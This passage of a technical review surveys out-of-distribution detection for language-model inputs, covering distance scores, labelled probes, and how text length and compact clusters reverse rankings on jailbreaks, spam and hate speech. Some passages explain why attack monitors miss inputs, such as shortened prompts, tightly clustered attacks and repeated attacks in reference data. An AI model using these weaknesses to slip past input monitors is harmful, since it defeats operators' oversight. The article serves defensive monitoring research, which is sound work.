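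Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection over all non-overlapping pairs is not learnable under three conditions. The first is that the classifiers have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is finite for typical neural networks. The second is that every possible input is flagged by at least one classifier, and the third is that there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept. For fully connected networks, detection over these pairs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and then only with a large enough network.

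The theorem does not strictly rule out a text detector, because there are only finitely many texts up to a fixed length. But if the normal and unfamiliar sources can be any two that share no texts, any text missing from the normal examples could belong to the unfamiliar source. The guarantee would then require examples of nearly everything that normal users might send.

These results use classification error, which depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a separate condition for AUROC, which does not depend on how common they are. Detection is learnable only if the best AUROC on a mixture of two unfamiliar distributions equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs on each distribution alone. This requires a single ranking that is as good as possible against both. The bell curves above do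 not meet this condition, because the best AUROC is 0.921 against either alternative but only 0.855 against an equal mixture of the two.

The theorems rule out a guarantee for a whole family of shifts, but a detector can still do very well on a particular one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from anything normal. Their procedure then amounts to nearest-neighbour detection, accepting every input within τ of a normal example and flagging the rest. This fits the finding that simple distance measures detect far shifts almost perfectly.

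This may still take an enormous number of examples. Nearly every normal input must lie within τ of one of the normal examples. If that requires splitting each dimension's range in half and having an example for every combination of halves, ten dimensions need about a thousand examples and a hundred need about 10³⁰.

### One shift among 4,096 directions

A calculation shows how much worse a detector can perform when the direction of an anomaly is unknown. Suppose normal activations have d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Anomalous activations have the same distribution, but shifted by a length s along one direction, which we can take as the first coordinate.

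A labelled probe that has found this direction scores each input by its first coordinate. Normal scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalous scores have mean s and variance 1. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal one is therefore normal with mean s and variance 2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The likelihood ratio in this model rises steadily with the first coordinate, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other detector can do better.

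The Mahalanobis distance here is just the ordinary distance from the origin. For a normal input, the squared distance is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, which follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and variance 2d. For an anomalous input, the first term becomes (z + s)² = z² + 2sz + s², where z is standard normal. This raises the mean by s² and the variance by 4s². The difference between the two squared distances then has mean s² and variance 4d + 4s², and it is close to normal when d is large, so

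AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / √(4d + 4s²)).

| Shift s | Labelled probe | Distance, d = 100 | Distance, d = 4,096 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.520 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.667 | 0.528 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

With s = 3 and d = 4,096, the shift adds 9 on average to a squared distance that varies by about 90 from one normal input to the next. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe catches 75% of the anomalies, compared with 1.3% for the distance score. The distance score would need a shift of about 17 to match the probe's AUROC at a shift of 3.

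If the shift is equally likely to point in any direction, the likelihood ratio depends only on an input's distance from the origin, so distance gives the best average AUROC over all directions. The loss in performance therefore comes from not knowing the direction, and a better one-class score would not remove it.

A text can differ from normal in many features at once. If it differs by 0.31 standard deviations in each of 4,096 coordinates, the total shift is 0.31 × √4,096, or about 20, and a distance measure detects it almost perfectly. A change of publisher or language may well alter many features slightly, while a subtle attack may alter only a few.

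### When activations vary mostly along a few directions

Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose 10 directions have a variance of 100 and the other 4,086 have a variance of 0.01. Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction to a variance of 1, so all 4,096 contribute equal noise, and the formula above still applies with s measured in standard deviations. Ordinary distance does not rescale, so nearly all of its noise comes from the 10 high-variance directions.

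| Shift | Labelled probe | Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 standard deviations along a large direction | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 3 standard deviations along a small direction | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 30 standard deviations along a small direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Ordinary distance does fairly well when the shift is along a direction in which normal text varies a lot, because the data then behave as if they had only 10 dimensions. Mahalanobis distance does best when an input moves along a direction in which normal text hardly varies, where a move of 3 units is 30 standard deviations. Choosing between the two scores therefore means guessing which directions anomalies will move along. The calculation covers only shifts in the mean, but anomalous activations can also differ from normal ones in their spread.

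### Equal information, unequal scores

In the example with s = 3, the probe and the distance score receive the same activations. Their AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.53 differ only because the probe was given the direction to use. Comparing a labelled attack probe with a one-class OOD detector is therefore unfair, and a gap between them does not show that attacks leave a stronger trace in the activations.

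Labels can help just as much with ordinary distribution shift. On the BBC summariser, a classifier trained to separate BBC articles from web pages detected CNN and Daily Mail articles far better than Mahalanobis distance did. But labels add little when Mahalanobis distance already works well, as it did for legal questions on LLaMA 7B.

Finding the direction also takes labeled data. If a probe's direction is the difference between the average of n attacks and the average of n normal inputs, then with s = 3 and d = 4,096 its AUROC is about 0.75 for n = 100, 0.94 for n = 1,000 and 0.98 for n = 10,000. The larger collections of malicious prompts are big enough to estimate the direction well, but an operator who has seen a new attack only a few dozen times can't detect it much better than one with no labels.

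The probe also works well on new attacks only if they shift the activations in a direction similar to the one it learned. If the two directions are at an angle θ, the AUROC falls to Φ(s cos θ/√2). For s = 3, that is 0.86 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at a right angle, which is chance and slightly worse than using distance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Real probes lose accuracy on new datasets but stay well above chance, so different attacks must shift the activations in partly similar directions.

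### Features trained for another task

The calculation assumes that the activations contain the difference. Li and colleagues argue that training a model for one task doesn't require it to represent what makes an input unfamiliar. They trained an image classifier that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because dogs share the features that separate cats from trucks. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

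Li and colleagues tested whether the information needed to detect unfamiliar images was missing from the activations or only diluted. They trained a linear classifier on labelled activations from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from an unfamiliar collection. On the hardest unfamiliar collection, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect, even with the largest model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale image data. They call this gap irreducible for any detector that uses the same activations, but that claim is too strong because they tested only a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might do better.

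Much of the remaining error came from dilution by irrelevant directions. Using the unfamiliar images to choose which directions to keep raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the labelled classifier. But the best 32 directions for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on two others. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using only normal data, improved detection little or not at all for these transformers.

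The experiments with activations all used image models. For language, Li and colleagues tested only the output confidence of BART, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of normal pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs based on image captions. But the caption pairs involve the same task and the same possible answers, so BART's high confidence may have been justified.

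The cats-and-dogs argument is also weaker for a general language model. Predicting the next word of any text requires information about its topic, style and language, so fewer differences should be missing from the activations. But a richer representation also has more directions that are irrelevant to any particular shift, which makes dilution worse.

### Training on sample outliers

If unfamiliar text is hard to detect because we don't know which directions to check, examples of it should help even when they don't match later inputs. Suppose a varied sample shows that unfamiliar texts differ from normal ones along only 10 of the 4,096 directions. A detector that measures distance along just those 10 has an AUROC of about 0.85 for s = 3, up from 0.53 with all 4,096, even if we can't predict which of the 10 the next shift will follow.

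AP-OOD, the attention-pooling method of Hofmann and colleagues, can train on such examples. When it does, it treats exp(−D) as the probability that a text is normal, where D is the text's squared distance from the reference. A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.90, and a distance of 3 gives 0.05. Training lowers the distances of normal texts and raises those of the sample outliers. On the BBC summariser, Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of web pages used as outliers from 0 to 10,000, and detection improved as the number grew.

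In the same calculation, if a real outlier shifts along a direction outside the chosen 10, the detector's AUROC is exactly 0.5, slightly worse than it was without the sample. Li and colleagues observed a similar failure when they trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

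A broader sample reduces this risk but does not remove it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier that recognizes ten kinds of object to be uncertain about a large, varied set of other photographs. It became better at detecting images from most of the unfamiliar collections, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images also fell by more than 10%, because it had learned to be uncertain about too much. AP-OOD avoids this loss of accuracy by training only the detector and leaving the language model unchanged.

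Good samples of outliers can be hard to find. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of translation from a less widely spoken language, which may have no large, varied collection of other texts to use as outliers. But published jailbreaks are plentiful, which gives attack detectors an advantage unrelated to the activations.

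## Why can a distance score rank unfamiliar inputs as more normal?

A distance score can rank unfamiliar inputs as more normal than the reference data if the unfamiliar inputs vary less. Their average may differ from the reference mean, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to recognise that difference, but most of them still lie closer to the reference mean than a typical normal input does. Saghir found these reversed rankings for hate speech, toxic chat messages and ironic tweets after removing differences in text length, which can make a detector look far better than it is. With length controlled, the score did no better on attacks than on ordinary distribution shift.

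### Nine numbers per text

Saghir's detector doesn't use whole activation vectors. It summarises how they change on their way through the model, using nine features, five of which come from the last token. If hₗ is that token's vector at layer ℓ, the cosine

cₗ = cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)

is 1 when the next layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged, and it falls as the layer turns the vector further. The detector records the average of these cosines, the lowest one, and the one about 17% of the way through the model. Two more features describe whether the large turns come in early or late layers.

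Another two features are based on how widely all the token vectors spread out at each layer. They measure how steeply this spread rises or falls through the model and how much it fluctuates. The last two compare the two parts of each layer, the attention mechanism and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. One measures how closely their outputs point in the same direction, and the other measures how attention's share of the total changes between early and late layers.

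The detector computes these nine numbers for a sample of normal texts, fits one mean and one covariance matrix to them, and scores new texts by Mahalanobis distance. The matrix has only 45 distinct entries, so a few hundred texts are enough to estimate it. Saghir ran the detector on five open models, from SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters to Qwen3 with 4 billion.

The direction of the score is fixed in advance, so a larger distance always counts as more anomalous. A researcher who has labels could reverse a score with an AUROC of 0.444 and report 0.556, but an operator without labelled anomalies cannot know that the score needs reversing.

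Saghir started with 21 features and kept nine, according to an earlier version of the paper that had a different title and made different claims. He dropped those that did little to help the distance score detect labelled anomalies, so the choice was partly supervised. This selection should raise the AUROC if it has any effect, so it probably didn't cause the reversed rankings. The main reversals also persisted when he varied the features and the model.

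### How length can produce a high score

Before testing distance, Saghir checked how much of an existing score's success came from text length. He adapted D²HScore, a hallucination detector that follows a text's vectors across layers, to score inputs. The adapted score had an AUROC of 0.919 on development data for text-message spam, but this fell to 0.530 when he compared spam only with normal messages of similar length. Controlling for length in the same way lowered the AUROC on jailbreaks from 0.836 to 0.455.

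Jailbreaks and spam messages are much longer on average than the benign prompts and normal messages they are compared with. In the datasets that the earlier version describes, jailbreaks average 331 tokens and benign prompts 103, while spam messages average 51 tokens and normal messages 21. Any measure that rises with length will separate these groups, even if it is unrelated to spam or jailbreaks.

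Some scores rise with text length because of how they are calculated. Attention entropy measures how evenly a token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. The token at position t has t tokens to attend to, so its highest possible entropy is log t. Averaged over all positions, this maximum is 3.67 for a text of 103 tokens and 4.81 for one of 331. A detector that uses raw attention entropy can therefore give long texts high scores whatever their content.

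Averaging token vectors, by contrast, tends to reduce the distance for longer texts. Suppose each token's vector deviates independently from a common mean, with a variance of 1 along some direction. The average of 21 tokens then has a variance of 1/21, or about 0.048, and the average of 51 tokens about 0.020. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect is weaker in practice, but longer texts should still lie closer to the common mean and so look more normal.

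In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and computed the average cosine similarity between the comments' embeddings at each length. As the length rose from 10 words to 150, similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, a model trained to compare sentences. With another sentence model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

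Subtracting the mean vector does not remove the effect of length. After Liu and Shu did this for DeBERTa, similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, so very short and very long comments each occupied their own region. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that length is not the fundamental cause of such crowding, because embedding models differ widely in how tightly they pack texts of the same length, and attributes the crowding to pooling instead. A detector still faces the same practical problem, because the pooled vector changes with length.

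Length may therefore explain some reversed rankings. The detectors in the earlier version of Saghir's paper used separate embedding models, and their tests did not control for length. With three BGE models, the detectors' AUROC on jailbreaks was between 0.10 and 0.19, so they usually ranked the long jailbreaks as more normal than the short benign prompts. But the same models scored 0.53 to 0.66 on spam, which is also longer than normal messages, so length cannot be the only cause.

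The same confound affects detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements in a model's answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that simple statistics of answer length often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

### What length matching discards

To match lengths, a researcher divides the texts into ranges of token length and compares normal and anomalous texts only within each range. Saghir's earlier version used ten ranges. If one range contains 40 jailbreaks and 5 benign prompts, keeping equal numbers of each means discarding 35 jailbreaks. If a range contains no benign prompts, all of its jailbreaks are discarded.

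Matching makes the results less certain because it reduces the effective sample size. In the earlier version, it reduced 400 texts per task to an effective 118 to 364. With 118 texts split evenly between the two groups, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the current samples are of similar size, the matched result of 0.455 on jailbreaks may be no different from chance.

The remaining texts are also unusual, since many are the shortest jailbreaks and the longest benign prompts. A matched AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well the score detects typical jailbreaks, which are several hundred tokens long and may have no benign counterpart of similar length.

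Matching inputs by length also removes length as a clue, even when it is informative. If a bank's customers rarely write more than 50 words, a 500-word message may deserve a closer look. But the bank can count words without reading any activations, and an attacker can often shorten a prompt. A length-matched AUROC is more useful for judging an activation-based detector because it measures what the activations add to a token count.

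### The same features, a reversed ranking

Hate speech is a good test of what remains after accounting for length, because the hateful and normal tweets in the earlier version's data have similar average lengths, at 28 and 27 tokens. On length-matched, held-out tweets, a linear classifier trained with labels on the nine features had an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444 using the same features. The features therefore contained some information about hate speech, but the distance score tended to rank the hateful tweets as more normal than the others.

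Saghir found the same contrast on ToxicChat, a collection of messages to chatbots. He then tested the method, unchanged, on two new datasets. The distance score's AUROC was 0.467 on Civil Comments, which contains toxic and ordinary comments from news sites, and 0.435 on a set of ironic and literal tweets. Irony isn't toxic, so the reversal isn't limited to offensive language.

The result on hate speech depends on the procedure. The earlier version reported a length-matched AUROC of 0.605 for a distance score on nine trajectory features, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, the two frozen tests make it less likely that the reversal comes from one unlucky choice of settings.

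*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found weak results on hate speech with a different method, which averaged the final-layer activations of Llama 3.2 1B and applied eight standard anomaly detectors. One of these, ECOD, scores how extreme a text is on each coordinate. Its AUROC was 0.464 on hate speech and 0.400 on another collection of offensive tweets. The second figure comes from only 21 offensive tweets, and neither test controlled for length.

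An AUROC below 0.5 means the anomalous texts tend to be closer to the reference mean than normal texts are. Dilution over many dimensions can't explain this. If anomalies differ from normal texts only in their average, irrelevant directions add noise that pushes the AUROC towards 0.5, but not past it. The detector also has only nine dimensions.

### Centre and spread

Let u be a text's nine features after subtracting the reference mean and rescaling them so that the reference data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The text's squared Mahalanobis distance is then ‖u‖². Now take a group of texts whose average is m, and write each u as m + (u − m). Expanding the square gives

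‖u‖² = ‖m‖² + 2m·(u − m) + ‖u − m‖².

The deviations u − m sum to zero over the group, so the middle term disappears from the average:

average of ‖u‖² = ‖m‖² + average of ‖u − m‖².

A group's mean squared distance from the reference is the squared distance from the reference to the group's centre, plus the mean squared distance of its members from that centre. A group whose centre is away from the reference can still have a smaller mean squared distance than normal texts if its members are close enough together.

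Saghir computed both parts on development data. For each part, the table gives the value for the anomalous texts minus the value for the normal ones, and the last column is the sum of the two differences.

| Task | Displacement of the centre | Spread within the group | Mean squared distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | +0.427 | −1.795 | −1.368 |
| Spam | +7.281 | +6.003 | +13.284 |

The centre of the hateful tweets was slightly farther from the reference mean than the centre of the normal tweets, but the hateful tweets varied much less among themselves. Their mean squared distance was therefore roughly 15% lower than that of normal texts, which is about 9 with nine rescaled features. Spam messages had a distant centre and a wider spread, both of which raised their distances.

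One coordinate is enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose normal texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalous texts follow one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The mean squared distance from 0 is 1 for the normal texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the anomalous ones. A classifier that treats higher values as more anomalous has an AUROC of 0.67. Squared distance has an AUROC of only 0.41, because normal texts lie far from 0 more often than anomalous ones do.

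The identity describes averages, but AUROC depends on how individual texts rank. Suppose every normal text has a squared distance of 9, 90% of anomalous texts have 8, and the other 10% have 38. The anomalous texts have the larger mean, 11, but the AUROC is 0.1. So a difference in mean distance suggests which group will tend to rank higher, but doesn't guarantee it.

It is not clear why hateful tweets vary less. One possible reason is that they use similar language about a few targets, while ordinary tweets cover many topics, from football to the weather. Many attacks may also vary less, since the prompts in a collection often share a style. If AdvBench's harmful requests were tightly clustered near the middle of the reference data, that would also explain why a mixture of Gaussians ranked them as more normal than safe prompts.

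### Broad references make reversal more likely

Almost any single source is compact compared with a varied reference. In the earlier example, where the reference mixes three sources, an unfamiliar source that varies as much as any one of them has only 1/25 of the reference's spread.

This may partly explain why Mahalanobis distance ranked posts from a single message board, 4chan, as more normal than text from the Pile's many sources. Length could also have contributed, because the detector averaged the token vectors and this test was not one of Saghir's matched comparisons.

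### What happens when the groups have equal spread?

To test whether spread affects the ranking, Saghir used the labels to give the normal and anomalous groups the same spread without moving their centres. The distance score improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

In the one-coordinate example, giving the anomalies the same standard deviation as normal texts can raise or lower the AUROC of squared distance. When the anomalies are compact and centred at 0.5, it raises the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.54. If they instead start with a standard deviation of 2, so that they vary more than normal texts, it lowers the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.54. For anomalies like spam, the extra spread is part of what makes them detectable.

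The experiment changes only the spread, so it is better evidence about the cause than the development figures alone. It doesn't provide a better detector, because an operator would need labelled anomalies to measure how much each group varies, and could use those labels to train a classifier instead.

### When anomalies are each other's neighbours

Compact groups of unfamiliar texts can also reverse the ranking from nearest-neighbour distance, even though it does not measure distance from a mean, if the reference data includes some of those texts. Cao and colleagues fitted their detectors to data that still contained the anomalies. Their set of 4,969 text messages included 144 spam messages. On this set, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.37 with activations from Llama 3.2 1B and 0.21 with those from Qwen2.5 1.5B.

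They observe that spam messages form compact clusters. If many advertise a prize in nearly the same words, each has close neighbours that are also spam, so its distance is small. A normal message about evening plans may have no neighbour as close. ECOD, which does not use neighbours, had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.66 on the same two sets of activations, so the activations did contain a signal in the expected direction.

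Clean reference data would remove this cause. An operator who builds a reference from past traffic should check it for repeated attacks, since even a few dozen copies of one prompt could make the next copy look normal. The effect also depends on the dataset. On a collection of spam emails, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.87 and 0.86 with the same two models, again fitted to mixed data.

### The same reversal in image models

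Reversed rankings appeared in image models years earlier. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models to estimate the probability of an image. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, even though such a model would be expected to assign low probability to images unlike its training data.

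The model used an average of 3.464 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 to encode the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Histograms of the scores showed that nearly the whole set of house numbers had shifted towards higher probability, so a few outliers could not have caused the result. Three types of model behaved this way, and averaging five copies of one type did not help.

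Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by centre and spread. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal means, they derive an approximation for the difference in average log-probability:

½ Tr[H(Σ_new − Σ_train)].

Here Σ_new and Σ_train are the covariance matrices of the two collections, H describes how log-probability curves around their common mean, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If log-probability decreases away from the mean in every direction, H is negative, so a collection with less variance gets a higher probability. For a Gaussian, log-probability is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so this is the same argument as for hate speech, except that here the two collections have the same centre.

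The results of Nalisnick and colleagues match two predictions of this explanation. Reducing an image's contrast towards grey lowers its variance, so it should make the image more probable, and it did for both collections. The reversal should also occur in only one direction, and a model trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 images a higher probability than house numbers. The derivation covers only a restricted type of model, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for the others.

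A detector could flag inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether the average likelihood of a group of images is close to what is typical of the training data. The test failed for one type of model trained on pictures of celebrities. Photographs of ordinary objects came closer to the typical value than new pictures of celebrities did, so no threshold could reject the objects while accepting the celebrities.

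The idea looks even less promising for the nine text features. If normal texts followed a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances would have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 4.2. The hateful tweets were closer by an average of 1.4, which is only a third of a standard deviation. Few of them would therefore be close enough to the mean to stand out.

### Attacks and ordinary shift at equal length

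Saghir also used length matching to compare the distance score on ordinary shifts and attacks. The ordinary shifts are DBpedia encyclopaedia entries, AG News articles, Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews. The attacks come from a set of prompt injections, JailbreakBench, and JailbreakHub, which contains jailbreaks that people had posted online.

| Test | Type | Length-matched AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
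| DBpedia | Ordinary shift | 0.792 |
| Prompt injection | Attack | 0.711 |
| AG News | Ordinary shift | 0.687 |
| JailbreakBench | Attack | 0.623 |
| Amazon | Ordinary shift | 0.566 |
| IMDB | Ordinary shift | 0.507 |
| JailbreakHub | Attack | 0.500 |

The average is 0.638 for ordinary shifts and 0.611 for attacks. Leaving out JailbreakHub would raise the attack average to 0.667, which is a bigger change than the gap between the two averages and would reverse their order. When the detector has no labels to learn from and can't use length as a cue, it no longer does clearly better on attacks.

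The ordinary shifts differ in difficulty, and Saghir does not say which classes count as normal for DBpedia, Amazon or IMDB. If the Amazon and IMDB tests treat positive reviews as normal and negative ones as unfamiliar, the two groups share their subject and much of their style, so an AUROC near 0.5 is unsurprising. A different choice of classes could raise or lower the average for ordinary shifts.

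The detector is also weak on most of these tests. It keeps nine numbers from each text and discards the rest of the activations, including most of the information about the text's topic. A stronger one-class detector might show that either attacks or ordinary shift are easier to detect, a difference this one misses.

Both the samples and the models are small. If the matched samples are about the size of those in the earlier version, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so a difference of 0.027 between the averages could easily be due to chance. The largest of the five models has 4 billion parameters, and results on small models may not hold for the larger ones that operators use. Min and colleagues' detector, for example, flagged many more plain harmful requests on the larger of two Qwen models.
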